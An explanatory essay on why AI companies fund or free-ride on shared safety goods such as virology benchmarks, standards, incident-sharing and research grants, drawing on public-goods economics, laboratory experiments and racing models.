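# Leadership and free-riding in coalitions that provide shared AI safety goods

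## What companies share when they cooperate on AI safety

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power, but they face some of the same dangers. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or it might act in ways its developer did not intend. Since 2016 some of these companies have set up joint bodies to work on such dangers, and governments and foundations have set up others. Their work includes tests, written standards, exchanges of incident reports and research grants.

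A product of AI safety work is a shared safety good when it benefits companies beyond the one that paid for it, including rivals that paid nothing. Economists would expect companies to leave this work to each other, and they often do. Some companies organise and pay for it anyway, and there are competing explanations for why they do so and what leads others to join.

### A test of virology knowledge

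SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in a virus laboratory. Many questions include a photograph or micrograph, and an AI model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. A model that does well could help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to cause harm, so developers want to know the score before they release it.

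According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the test drew on the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started with philanthropic donors in late 2023. The Forum is an industry non-profit founded by the same four companies. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records an additional $37,000 grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy in March 2025 to measure how a group of human experts scores on the same questions.

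More organizations use the tests than fund them. The Frontier Model Forum's grant update, *Latest from the FMF*, lists safety teams, regulators and academic researchers as eligible to receive the dataset. SecureBio counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that cite its tests in their risk frameworks or in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. Neither Meta nor xAI appears among the fund's named supporters. Time's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that xAI acknowledged the research in a memo in early 2025 and said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards on virology questions. SecureBio also publishes a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, so a developer can benefit without asking.

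Suppose that Anthropic had paid the full cost of the test. Google could still run it for little more than the cost of computing, without making it less useful to Anthropic. Nobody can stop others from using a public good, and one user's use does not diminish it. The published finding that leading models now outscore human experts on such questions is a public good. The question set is a club good, which members can share without using it up and can keep from non-members, because SecureBio can decide who receives it. Nearly anyone with a professional reason to use the set can get access.

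There is good reason to keep some control over test questions. Some of the material is sensitive, and if the questions leaked into the text used to train models, later scores would measure memorization. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a newer biosecurity test, goes further by giving the public two paired examples and restricting access to the full set of 107 evaluations.

The virology test is also pre-competitive work, meaning work that rivals do jointly because none of them expects to compete on its result. No developer wins customers by owning a better virology test. That could change if hospitals began to choose suppliers by their scores. The developers would still share the test, but they would compete on their scores and might start arguing about the questions.

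A company free-rides when it benefits from a shared good but contributes less than it would if the good depended on its contribution. This is hard to prove because it depends on what the company would have done in other circumstances. xAI cited SecureBio's tests but does not appear among the fund's supporters. It was free-riding only if it would have paid for something similar had nobody else done so, and no outsider can observe that. Under this definition, a company that would never have paid because it doesn't care about virology risk is not a free-rider, though its indifference does not reflect well on it.

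### Five kinds of shared good

Lawyers and economists have listed various ways AI companies could cooperate. The list in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes joint testing, the exchange of incident reports, pooled computing power, common standards and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A pause is a promise about conduct and produces nothing that others can use. Most of the other items fall under evaluations, standards, incident and threat exchange, research funding or auditing capacity. These categories differ considerably in whom a contributor can exclude and in what it gives up by contributing.

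Whoever holds an evaluation's questions controls access to it, as in the virology case. Contributing an evaluation takes money and the time of scarce experts, and a company that shares a test from its own laboratory also shows its rivals which abilities worry it. The expense recurs because somebody must pay for a harder test once models saturate the old one, meaning that they score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly saturated all the publicly described biology benchmarks. The named funders of ABC-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out biological tasks, are two philanthropic organizations, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), major AI firms already use the benchmark before releasing models.

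Standards are harder to restrict to contributors. Anyone can read the Forum's technical reports on how to assess a model's dangerous abilities, and a rival that adopts a standard it didn't help write benefits the writers, since a standard gains value as more companies follow it. A standards body can, however, limit who takes part in the drafting. Contributors spend staff time on drafting and have to wait for the standard to be finished. They also lose some freedom, because a company that has helped set a threshold will find it awkward to ignore. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, reports that the international standards organisations have strong reputations and sound procedures but struggle with participation, adoption and the speed of the technology. It recommends that these traditional bodies keep to well-established "trailing-edge"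 issues.

Companies that exchange information about incidents and threats mainly give up secrets. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, such as ways around the safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members can easily exclude outsiders by not sending them the reports. But a report may reveal a member's problems to its closest competitors, perhaps including a flaw it has yet to fix. Felstead adds that companies fear antitrust authorities will object when competitors exchange sensitive information, and that this fear can deter them even when it is unfounded. He also notes that few details of the Forum's mechanism are public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every member reports its own problems or whether some free-ride by only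 reading other members' reports.

Some of this information needs tighter restrictions than the rest. An issue brief that the Forum published in the same month proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests. Companies would make some results public, share some only with trusted expert networks, and keep some to themselves. A single piece of safety work can therefore produce a public good, a club good and a private asset.

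Companies that fund shared safety research contribute mostly money, and they cannot keep rivals from using the results once they are published. The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum and Sentinel Bio also jointly funded an eight-week laboratory trial in 2025 in which beginners attempted biological tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that access to the models did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, though so few participants in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. A developer that paid nothing can cite that finding, with the same caveats, as freely as one that paid. The funders also gave up some control, because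 the researchers consulted them on parts of the design but kept authority over it. The funders could therefore have paid for unfavorable findings about their own products.

Auditing capacity, the supply of outside people with the skill and access to examine an AI company, is only partly a shared good. Methods, training and agreed terms of access can be shared because each new auditor and each newly audited company can reuse them, but a team that spends October at Google cannot also spend it at OpenAI. Many companies may need auditors at the same time. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, that agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

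A company that lets outside evaluators examine it gives up some privacy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for independent evaluators, set out what it wants in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI company, should see what highly privileged employees see, talk candidly with staff one to one, and be able to publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. The forum also wants funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

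Safety work can delay a product, and that loss does not show up in any budget. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that money and people spent on safety could have gone into finishing a product sooner, which matters if being first to market is an advantage. They concede that it may not be, since latecomers can learn from the front-runner's research and often overtake it. How much a company sacrifices by holding a model back for more testing therefore depends on how long a lead lasts, which the companies themselves may not know.

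### The bodies that do the organising

Two companies can cooperate directly, and some have, but most of the work goes through a standing body. The table gives the main ones.

| Body | Founded | Organiser | Who pays | Main product | Latest confirmed activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Companies and foundations | Guidance on responsible practice | 2025 |
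| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Mainly member companies | Technical reports, threat exchange, research grants | 2026 |
| MLCommons' safety benchmark work | 2023 | MLCommons, an engineering consortium | Mainly member companies | AILuminate, a test of harmful chatbot answers | 2025 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Google and other technology companies | Sponsoring companies | Security guidance and open-source tools | 2025 |
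| Consortium at NIST, the US standards agency | 2024 | US government | Government; members lend staff | Guidance on measuring AI risk | 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | UK government | Taxpayers | Model tests and testing software | 2026 |
| AI Evaluator Forum | By 2026 | Independent evaluators | Unclear | AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations | 2026 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Not announced | Rules for testing, incident reports and auditors | No launch reported by December 2026 |

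A body with an older year in the last column may still be active, but its later activity is unconfirmed. The last row is the least settled. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a hope that it will launch by early 2027.

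Google helped to found at least four of the eight. xAI founded none, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described it in July 2026 as the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. Counting signatures would rank the companies differently. In November 2026 ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed a "Paris call" that commits them to some independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had settled how to enforce the pledges. Signing takes few resources until someone acts on the pledge, so money, staff and access are better measures of who contributes.

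### What a contributor gets back

A company that pays for shared work may gain revenue, reputation, or some other private benefit, such as information or influence. Each type of benefit should leave different evidence.

Revenue is the most direct motive. Askell and colleagues give the standard argument that buyers who prefer safe products will pay more for them, or avoid unsafe ones, if they can tell which are safe. Buyers usually cannot tell with complex AI systems, and a shared test or recognised standard might help. If revenue were the motive, we would expect customer contracts to require particular tests, sales material to quote the results, and spending to go where customers ask for it. Companies would probably show little enthusiasm for a confidential threat exchange, because customers never see it.

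Reputation is a company's standing with the public, officials and potential recruits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appealed to it in July 2026 when he proposed a body to test frontier models. He told Axios that having its model tested would signal that a laboratory matters, and he called this a "prestige kind of asset", TechCentral reports. He was promoting his own plan, so the remark is better evidence of what he thought would persuade other companies than of why Google takes part. A company that contributes for the sake of its reputation would favour contributions that carry its name and would announce them when scrutiny is high, after an accident or before a legislative hearing. It would have little reason to keep contributing once the attention had passed.

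The remaining private benefits, influence and information, are harder to see from outside. In the laboratory trial, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that the researchers consulted on design and that authorised publication. A seat on the board brings early knowledge of the results and a say in what becomes public. It doesn't reveal a funder's motive, since a funder that cared only about the science would want a seat too. A standard that matches what its sponsor already does and requires competitors to change would be stronger evidence that the sponsor was seeking influence. If members attended the confidential briefings but skipped the rest of the work, that would be stronger evidence that they were seeking information.

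Avoiding regulation is itself a shared good, with the same free-rider problem. If a government holds back because the industry polices itself, every company gains, including those that did none of the policing. Askell and colleagues count burdensome regulation among the drawbacks of releasing unsafe products, so avoiding it may look like a fourth return. But it can explain why one company contributes and another does not only if the contributor also gets to shape the rules that replace the regulation.

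The argument so far assumes that companies want only profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption as a worst case, but say they find it implausible because companies consist of people, many of whom care what their products do. Such concern should show up as costly contributions that few outsiders hear about and that bring the company neither customers nor influence over joint decisions.

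## Why companies free-ride on shared safety work

Suppose six companies care only about profit and could all use the same test for dangerous capabilities. Each dollar that anyone spends on the test saves every company 30 cents, perhaps in staff time or avoided mistakes. Together the six save $1.80, so as a group they come out 80 cents ahead. But the company that spends the dollar gets back only 30 cents, so it loses 70 cents.

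If all six companies put in a dollar, each receives $1.80 and comes out 80 cents ahead. Any one of them could do better by keeping its dollar and collecting $1.50 from the others' spending. A company gains by holding back however many of the others pay, because it saves a dollar and loses only 30 cents. So none of them pays, even if all are well informed and mean no harm, and each forgoes the 80 cents.

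Free-riding arises only when each dollar spent returns less than a dollar to the company that pays and more than a dollar to the group. If the payer got back $1.10, it would build the test alone. One way to check for free-riding is to ask whether the six companies would pay if they merged. Here the merged company would, because it would collect the whole $1.80. A merger would end free-riding among the companies, but it would not end their neglect of outsiders. The merged company would still refuse safety work that returned 90 cents on the dollar to the industry and five dollars to the public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this second problem: companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

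According to Askell and colleagues, AI developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, risk little by cooperating alone, and gain little by not cooperating when others do. In the six-company case, a company gains 80 cents from full cooperation, risks 70 cents by paying alone, and gains 70 cents by not paying when the others do. Trust doesn't help much here, because a company that is certain the other five will pay still saves 70 cents by not joining them.

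### Large groups and large members

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain if it did. Social scientists had assumed that groups act on their interests much as individuals do. Members of a large group will not contribute unless someone forces them to or offers them a separate reward. A small group may produce some of the shared good, but usually less than would be best for its members.

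His reasoning depends on each member's share of the group's gain. A member will provide the good alone if its own gain exceeds the whole cost. It will keep adding to the good until its share of the group's extra gain equals the extra cost. A company that receives a quarter of the benefit therefore stops spending when another dollar would bring the group four dollars in benefit. The group would be better off if spending continued until another dollar brought it only one dollar in benefit.

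Suppose a test costs $1 million and is worth $1.8 million to the six companies together. If they benefit equally, each would gain only $300,000, so nobody builds it. If one company has most of the customers and receives two-thirds of the benefit, it gains $1.2 million and builds the test alone. The other five share the remaining $600,000 of benefits without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. Unequal benefits make it more likely that the group gets a test. The next section covers members who gain enough to pay alone.

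The large company could threaten to cut its spending unless the others contribute. Olson thought such threats would rarely work, because the large member would suffer most from carrying them out. But he allowed that the large member might not pay for everything. After spending heavily on the good, it values its remaining money more, while members that paid nothing are better off than before and may want to buy a little more of it.

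His claim about group size needs qualifying. A member's decision depends on its own gain and cost, and neither depends on the number of members. If a seventh company begins to use the shared test, the payer still gets its 30 cents. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when identical participants' efforts add up, total effort stays the same as their number grows, but the ideal amount rises, so the shortfall widens. A larger group does produce less when members have to divide the benefit, or when each new member makes the work harder to organise.

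There are only a handful of frontier developers, so it should be fairly easy for them to organise. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) relies on this in its proposal to make developers liable for disasters. Only the developers would then have to coordinate on safety research, instead of countless potential victims.

Olson also noticed that companies in a market want fewer competitors, since one firm's sale is another's loss. When they seek a benefit that sharing doesn't use up, such as a change in the law, they want more companies to join and split the cost. AI developers are in both positions. A developer wants its rivals to help pay for a virology test, but the test may also help them release their next models sooner. If the payer in the six-company case lost 5 cents of business to each of its five rivals in this way, its return would fall from 30 cents to 5.

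### What happens when someone else pays

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models how a contributor responds to other people's contributions, which Olson did not work out. Each participant divides a budget between its own uses and a shared good, taking the others' contributions as given. The model reaches equilibrium when no participant wants to change its own contribution.

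Suppose two companies have budgets of 100 and 40, in millions of dollars, and each company's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the total amount of the shared good. If the richer company gives an amount *g* and the other gives nothing, the richer company's payoff is (100 − *g*) × *g*, which is highest when *g* is 50. The smaller company's payoff is then 40 × 50, or 2,000. Giving 1 would lower its payoff to 39 × 51, or 1,989, so it gives nothing.

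The smaller company is free-riding, because it would have given 20 on its own. The richer company gives what it would have given alone, but that is too little for the pair. If it gave 62 and the smaller company gave 8, the shared good would reach 70 and both would be better off, with payoffs of 2,660 and 2,240 instead of 2,500 and 2,000. Neither would keep to this arrangement voluntarily. Once the smaller company had given its 8, for example, the richer one would do best to give only 46.

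An outside grant raises total funding by less than the amount of the grant. If a foundation gives 10, the richer company cuts its gift from 50 to 45, and the total rises only to 55. Economists call it crowding out when private contributions fall because someone else pays for the same good. Crowding out is complete if a government raises the 10 by taxing the richer company, which then gives 40, so the total stays at 50. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that moving money among contributors leaves the total unchanged as long as the same participants keep contributing. A tax of 10 on the smaller company, which gives nothing, would raise the total to 55.

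The form of the grant also affects the total. If the foundation offers to add 20 cents to each dollar the companies give, the richer company still gives 50, the foundation again spends 10, and the total is 60 rather than 55. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* recommends a match of this general kind for safety research, with a government top-up that grows steeply with the number of contributors.

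Small companies might even gain by giving money to a large one. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which such a transfer makes everyone better off. If one company has a budget of 100 and three have budgets of 40, a payment of 1 from each small company raises the large one's budget to 103 and its gift to 51.5. Each small company's payoff rises from 2,000 to 2,008.5. But all three have to pay, and each would prefer to leave the payments to the other two.

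Regulation can also lead companies to do less safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, say for use in hospitals. If a regulator sets a modest safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can do less because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. In one case, the adapted product ends up less safe than it would have been with no regulation.

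The budget model is seriously flawed as a description of how people behave. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, lists three long-standing findings that conflict with it: many people contribute to public goods, they contribute a lot, and government money does not displace private money dollar for dollar. The model also implies that contributors with the same tastes should have equal amounts left for private use, which no one would expect of Google and Anthropic. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) traces these problems to the assumption that givers care about their own gift only because it adds to the total, and concludes that economists should reconsider why people give.

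The four companies that founded the AI Safety Fund differ greatly in size, yet the smaller ones contributed too. If all four had valued the research equally and wanted nothing else, the smaller ones should have let the largest pay for it. Either they valued the research more than the others did, or they also benefited from being contributors. If they benefited from being contributors, a new government grant would displace less of their money than the model predicts, because a company cannot get credit or a board seat from someone else's payment.

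### Adding up, best shots and weakest links

So far every contribution has added to a common total. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined other ways separate efforts might combine, and Varian applied them to the reliability of computer systems. Varian gives the example of a city defended by walls. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total effort on a single wall, on the lowest point of that wall, or on the highest of several walls.

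A benchmark is close to a best-shot good, whose level depends on the largest single contribution. Once one good virology test exists, a second of the same quality adds little. If a test costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to each of six companies, any of them would pay for it, but each would prefer that another did. If it is worth $3 million to each, nobody pays, even though the six together value it at $18 million. In Varian's model, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides the whole good, even if another could provide it more cheaply. For example, a company with many worried customers might build a test that a rival with better biologists could have built for half the price.

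Avoiding an accident that discredits the whole industry is closer to a weakest-link good, whose level depends on the smallest contribution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes developers' common interest in avoiding "an AI Three Mile Island", referring to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. After such a disaster, the public could lose trust in every developer, including those that had been careful.

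Incentives differ for weakest-link goods, whose benefit depends on the company that spends least. Suppose each of the six companies now receives $1.80 for every dollar that company spends. If five of them spend a dollar, the sixth does too, since holding back would save it $1 but lose it $1.80. If any company spends nothing, the others get nothing for their money and stop too. Both outcomes are stable. Trust does help here, because a company that expects the rest to pay wants to pay as well.

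In practice the companies would not care equally. Varian finds that the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits what the group can achieve, and that reliability falls as more participants with differing costs join. A start-up with little money or reputation to lose could set the standard of care for everyone. It might free-ride on the industry's good name while putting it at risk.

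The problem remains even when companies mean well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone does harm by mistake rises with the number of well-meaning but uncoordinated actors. If six companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one does so is about 26 per cent.

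Most other AI safety goods combine these patterns. Companies' contributions of research grants, auditing capacity and incident reports mostly add to a shared total, although one company can build the system for exchanging reports. Drafting a standard is nearly a best-shot task because a few experts can do it well, but the protection the standard gives may depend on the company that follows it least. The patterns fit only approximately. For example, a second benchmark can expose mistakes in the first, and an accident involving the most capable model might do more damage than one at the least careful company.

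### What people do in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these patterns in experiments where people chose their contributions in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer also noted that people free-ride far less on public goods than traditional theory predicts.

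Economists have run many experiments on goods that depend on the total contributed. In a common design, four students each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put in a shared account. Each token in the account pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who put in nothing. Contributing a token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but leaves the giver 0.6 tokens worse off, which is close to the payoffs for the six companies. A player who cares only about money should give nothing. Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

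Most players give something. *Public Goods*, Ledyard's survey of this research, put typical contributions at 40 to 60 per cent of the tokens in one-round games and in the first round of repeated games. Contributions then decline from round to round, though they usually stay above zero.

In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr looked for an explanation by asking 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. The students were paid according to their answers. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, and less beyond it.

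Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, and this alone could produce the decline. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall from 50 per cent of the tokens to 40, 32, 26 and then about 20 per cent, even though nobody has decided to free-ride completely. These experiments had no designated leader; the next section covers experiments in which one person gives first.

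The experiments suggest that people respond to how contributions combine and to what others give, and executives may do the same. They do not show that half of AI companies are conditional cooperators, because the students played anonymously for small sums and usually could not talk to each other. Companies know who their rivals are, may deal with them for decades, and answer to shareholders. Long relationships might make them more cooperative than students, while pressure for profit might make them less so.

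Players in the laboratory also know exactly what a token is worth, so they have no reason to disagree about the value of the shared account. They are not competing for customers, so one player's gain does not take business from another. Outside the laboratory, either disagreement about value or competition could keep a company from contributing, even if it had no wish to free-ride.

### Other reasons for not paying

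Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat racing, corporate indifference and failures of collective action as separate factors that worsen AI risks. Any of them can leave safety work undone. A racing company neglects the work because the time it takes would let a rival get ahead. Askell and colleagues observe that this race may have no finish line, so companies could keep hurrying to stay ahead even if none expected to win outright.

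*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models racing but not free-riding on safety work. Two firms choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Neither firm pays for safety progress or can affect it, so neither can free-ride on the other's safety work.

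Two rival firms may race because each one's profits rise with its own capability and fall with the other's. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader holds back so that safety can catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

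Suppose, for illustration, that both firms' profits would grow by 4 per cent a year at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast, so profits would grow by 2 per cent if the firms kept pace with it. If the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold, they would earn more by pacing than by racing only if racing carried a constant risk of disaster of more than about 2 per cent a year.

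Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But in a version of the model where risk rises steadily with distance beyond the threshold, racing is still possible even when safety advances at nearly full speed. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder when a company can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model has no data on real companies, so it doesn't show that any of them is racing. Its results do show that a well-funded pool of shared tests might not slow a race, and that racing companies may need to see what their rivals are building before they hold back.

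A company may also be unable to contribute. It might have cash, for example, but no biologist who could help design a virology test. Such a company would contribute once it had the means. The smaller company in the budget model, by contrast, had 40 and could have spared 8. Even with a budget of 50, it would still give nothing, because the richer company already supplies more than the smaller one would buy for itself.

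Finally, a company may think the work isn't worth much. It might believe that virology questions measure book knowledge and are weak evidence of whether a beginner could make a weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial was inconclusive, so it did not settle the question. A company that holds this view would not pay for the test even if nobody else did.

These explanations lead to different expectations, although a single company can fit more than one of them.

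| Reason for not paying | If the other payers withdrew | If all companies could agree to a binding deal to pay | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | It would start paying, provided the good is worth the cost to it | It would accept if its share of the cost were below its benefit | It uses the shared work and spends little on its own version |
| Racing | It would still avoid work that delays its products | It would accept if the deal slowed its rivals too and it could check that they complied | It pays for work that takes money but refuses work that takes time |
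| Inability | It would still not pay | It would need help to take part | It contributes after receiving staff or money |
| Disagreement | It would not pay or look for a replacement | It would refuse | It ignores the results even when they are free |

Offering companies a binding deal would separate disagreement from free-riding fairly well. In the six-company case, every free-rider would sign, since each gains 80 cents if all must pay. The offer would be less useful for telling free-riding from racing, because a racing company might also sign. Comparing a company's behavior across different kinds of safety work would help with that. If it gives generously to research funds but refuses to wait for test results before a release, racing is the better explanation. A company that spends heavily on its own tests but keeps them from its rivals is also a poor example of free-riding, since it may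 be withholding them for fear of helping those rivals.

Public statements are weaker evidence. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities. These statements are consistent with industry leaders feeling caught in a race, but they are easy to make, and critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. Internal budgets and minutes would be more informative, especially if they recorded that a company had wanted a test and decided to wait for someone else to build it.

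xAI's acknowledgement of the virology research makes complete disagreement a little less likely, but its absence from the list of funders fits free-riding, racing and a lack of spare staff about equally well. Better evidence could come when a benchmark saturates and its usual funders decline to replace it. If a company that had only used the old test then paid for a new one, it had probably been free-riding. If it did nothing, the result would be harder to read, because a benchmark needs only one payer and the company might still be waiting for another to step forward.

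## Why some companies lead

One company often does take the lead on safety, which can mean paying for a shared good alone, acting first in the hope that rivals will copy it, or bringing rivals together to do the work. A company that pays alone must gain enough to justify the whole cost. A company that acts first takes a risk on how its rivals will respond. An organiser may contribute little of its own money and still benefit from the role.

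### Paying alone

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a good to provide it alone. The company in the previous section that would gain $1.2 million from a $1 million test makes its group privileged. The company has reason to fund the test even if it doesn't trust its rivals, consult them or care about the industry.

Anthropic may have been in this position in July 2024, when it offered to pay outside organisations for harder tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or deception. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* quotes the company as saying that the tests would benefit the whole field and that demand for good ones exceeded supply. Anthropic had already promised to check its models for dangerous abilities, so it needed such tests whether or not anyone else used them.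 But other leading developers had made similar promises and needed tests too.

A group can have too many members willing to pay. Any company would buy the best-shot test, but would rather leave it to a rival. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this kind of situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. In his model, identical players decide at the same moment without consulting each other. Suppose the test costs $2.5 million and is worth $10 million to every company that could use it.

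A company that pays is certain to net $7.5 million. A company that refuses nets $10 million if anyone else pays and nothing if nobody does. If all the companies behave alike, the only equilibrium is one in which each decides at random, with odds that make paying and refusing equally good on average. The chance that all the others refuse must then equal the cost divided by the benefit, which here is a quarter. If c is the cost, b the benefit, n the number of companies, and q the chance that each one refuses, then q^(n−1) = c/b, and the chance that nobody pays is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

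With two companies, each refuses to pay for the test a quarter of the time, so about 6 per cent of the time neither pays. With six, each refuses about 76 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 19 per cent. The chance that two or more of the six pay for the same test is 45 per cent. On average each company gains $7.5 million, the same as if it had bought the test itself, so it gains nothing from having five rivals who could also pay.

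People in laboratory experiments do somewhat better than the model predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But contrary to the model, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all.

Unlike Diekmann's players, companies can watch each other and wait. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff modelled this waiting in *Dragon-slaying and Ballroom Dancing* (1984). Each person knows their own cost of providing the good but not anyone else's, and everyone loses by delay. People with low costs lose the most by waiting, so they give in sooner. The person with the lowest cost therefore provides the good, but only after a delay, because nobody knows at first who that person is.

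Suppose, for illustration, that each company's cost of providing a test is equally likely to be anything from zero to the test's full value, and that companies discount a delayed benefit by 10 per cent a year. A company whose cost is a quarter of the value would wait about five and a half months if it had one rival, but more than two years if it had five, because a company with a lower cost would be more likely to act. But a group of six is also more likely to include a company with a very low cost. The lowest cost averages a third of the value among two companies and a seventh among six. Companies with those costs would wait about 11 months and seven and a half months respectively, so the larger group may get its test sooner.

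Project Glasswing fits this picture fairly well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It said it would give access to organisations that defend important systems, not to everyone. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Few other companies, if any, could have supplied such a model that month, so Anthropic was probably the lowest-cost provider.

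When somebody repairs a flaw in widely used free software, every company that runs the software is safer, including AI developers outside the project. Anthropic's own sacrifice is harder to estimate. The $100 million in credits was a maximum, and a credit costs Anthropic only the computing power behind it, which is probably worth less than the listed price. In return, Anthropic got expert reports on how the model performed, a good deal of publicity, and very large customers who would have to pay once their credits ran out. Holding the model back from everyone else cost it sales, although a company short of computing power might have limited the release anyway. Anthropic did give its partners the model, but whether it lost money overall depends on how many of the credits they used and how much business followed.

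### Moving first

A company can pay for a shared safety good alone, without needing others to follow. It can also lead by example, contributing first and visibly so that others reciprocate or revise their view of what the good is worth.

Benjamin Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) explains how a leader's example could change people's minds. It describes a team in which only the leader knows how valuable a project is. If she tells the others it is valuable, they have reason to doubt her, because they know she would profit from their effort even if the project were poor. Working hard herself is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice from her.

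Suppose two partners split a project's proceeds equally, each unit of effort brings in either $1 or $2, and *e* units of effort cost the person who makes them *e*²/2 dollars. If both know that the return is $2, each puts in one unit, which is half the amount that would be best for the pair. Now suppose that only the leader knows. To convince her partner that the return is $2, she has to put in about 1.21 units, because a leader who knew it was only $1 would gain by putting in any smaller amount that convinced him. Her partner then puts in one unit. The leader's extra effort offsets a little of the free-riding, so the pair earns more than if both had known the return from the start.

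Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested the idea in *Leading-by-example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (2007). In effect, each of two players had one token to keep or contribute. A contributed token paid each player 0, 0.75 or 1.5 tokens, with equal probability. Players have a reason to contribute at 1.5 but not at 0. At 0.75, a contribution brings the pair 1.5 tokens in total but leaves the contributor 0.25 tokens worse off. The experimenters varied whether one or both players knew the value, and whether they moved at the same time or in turn.

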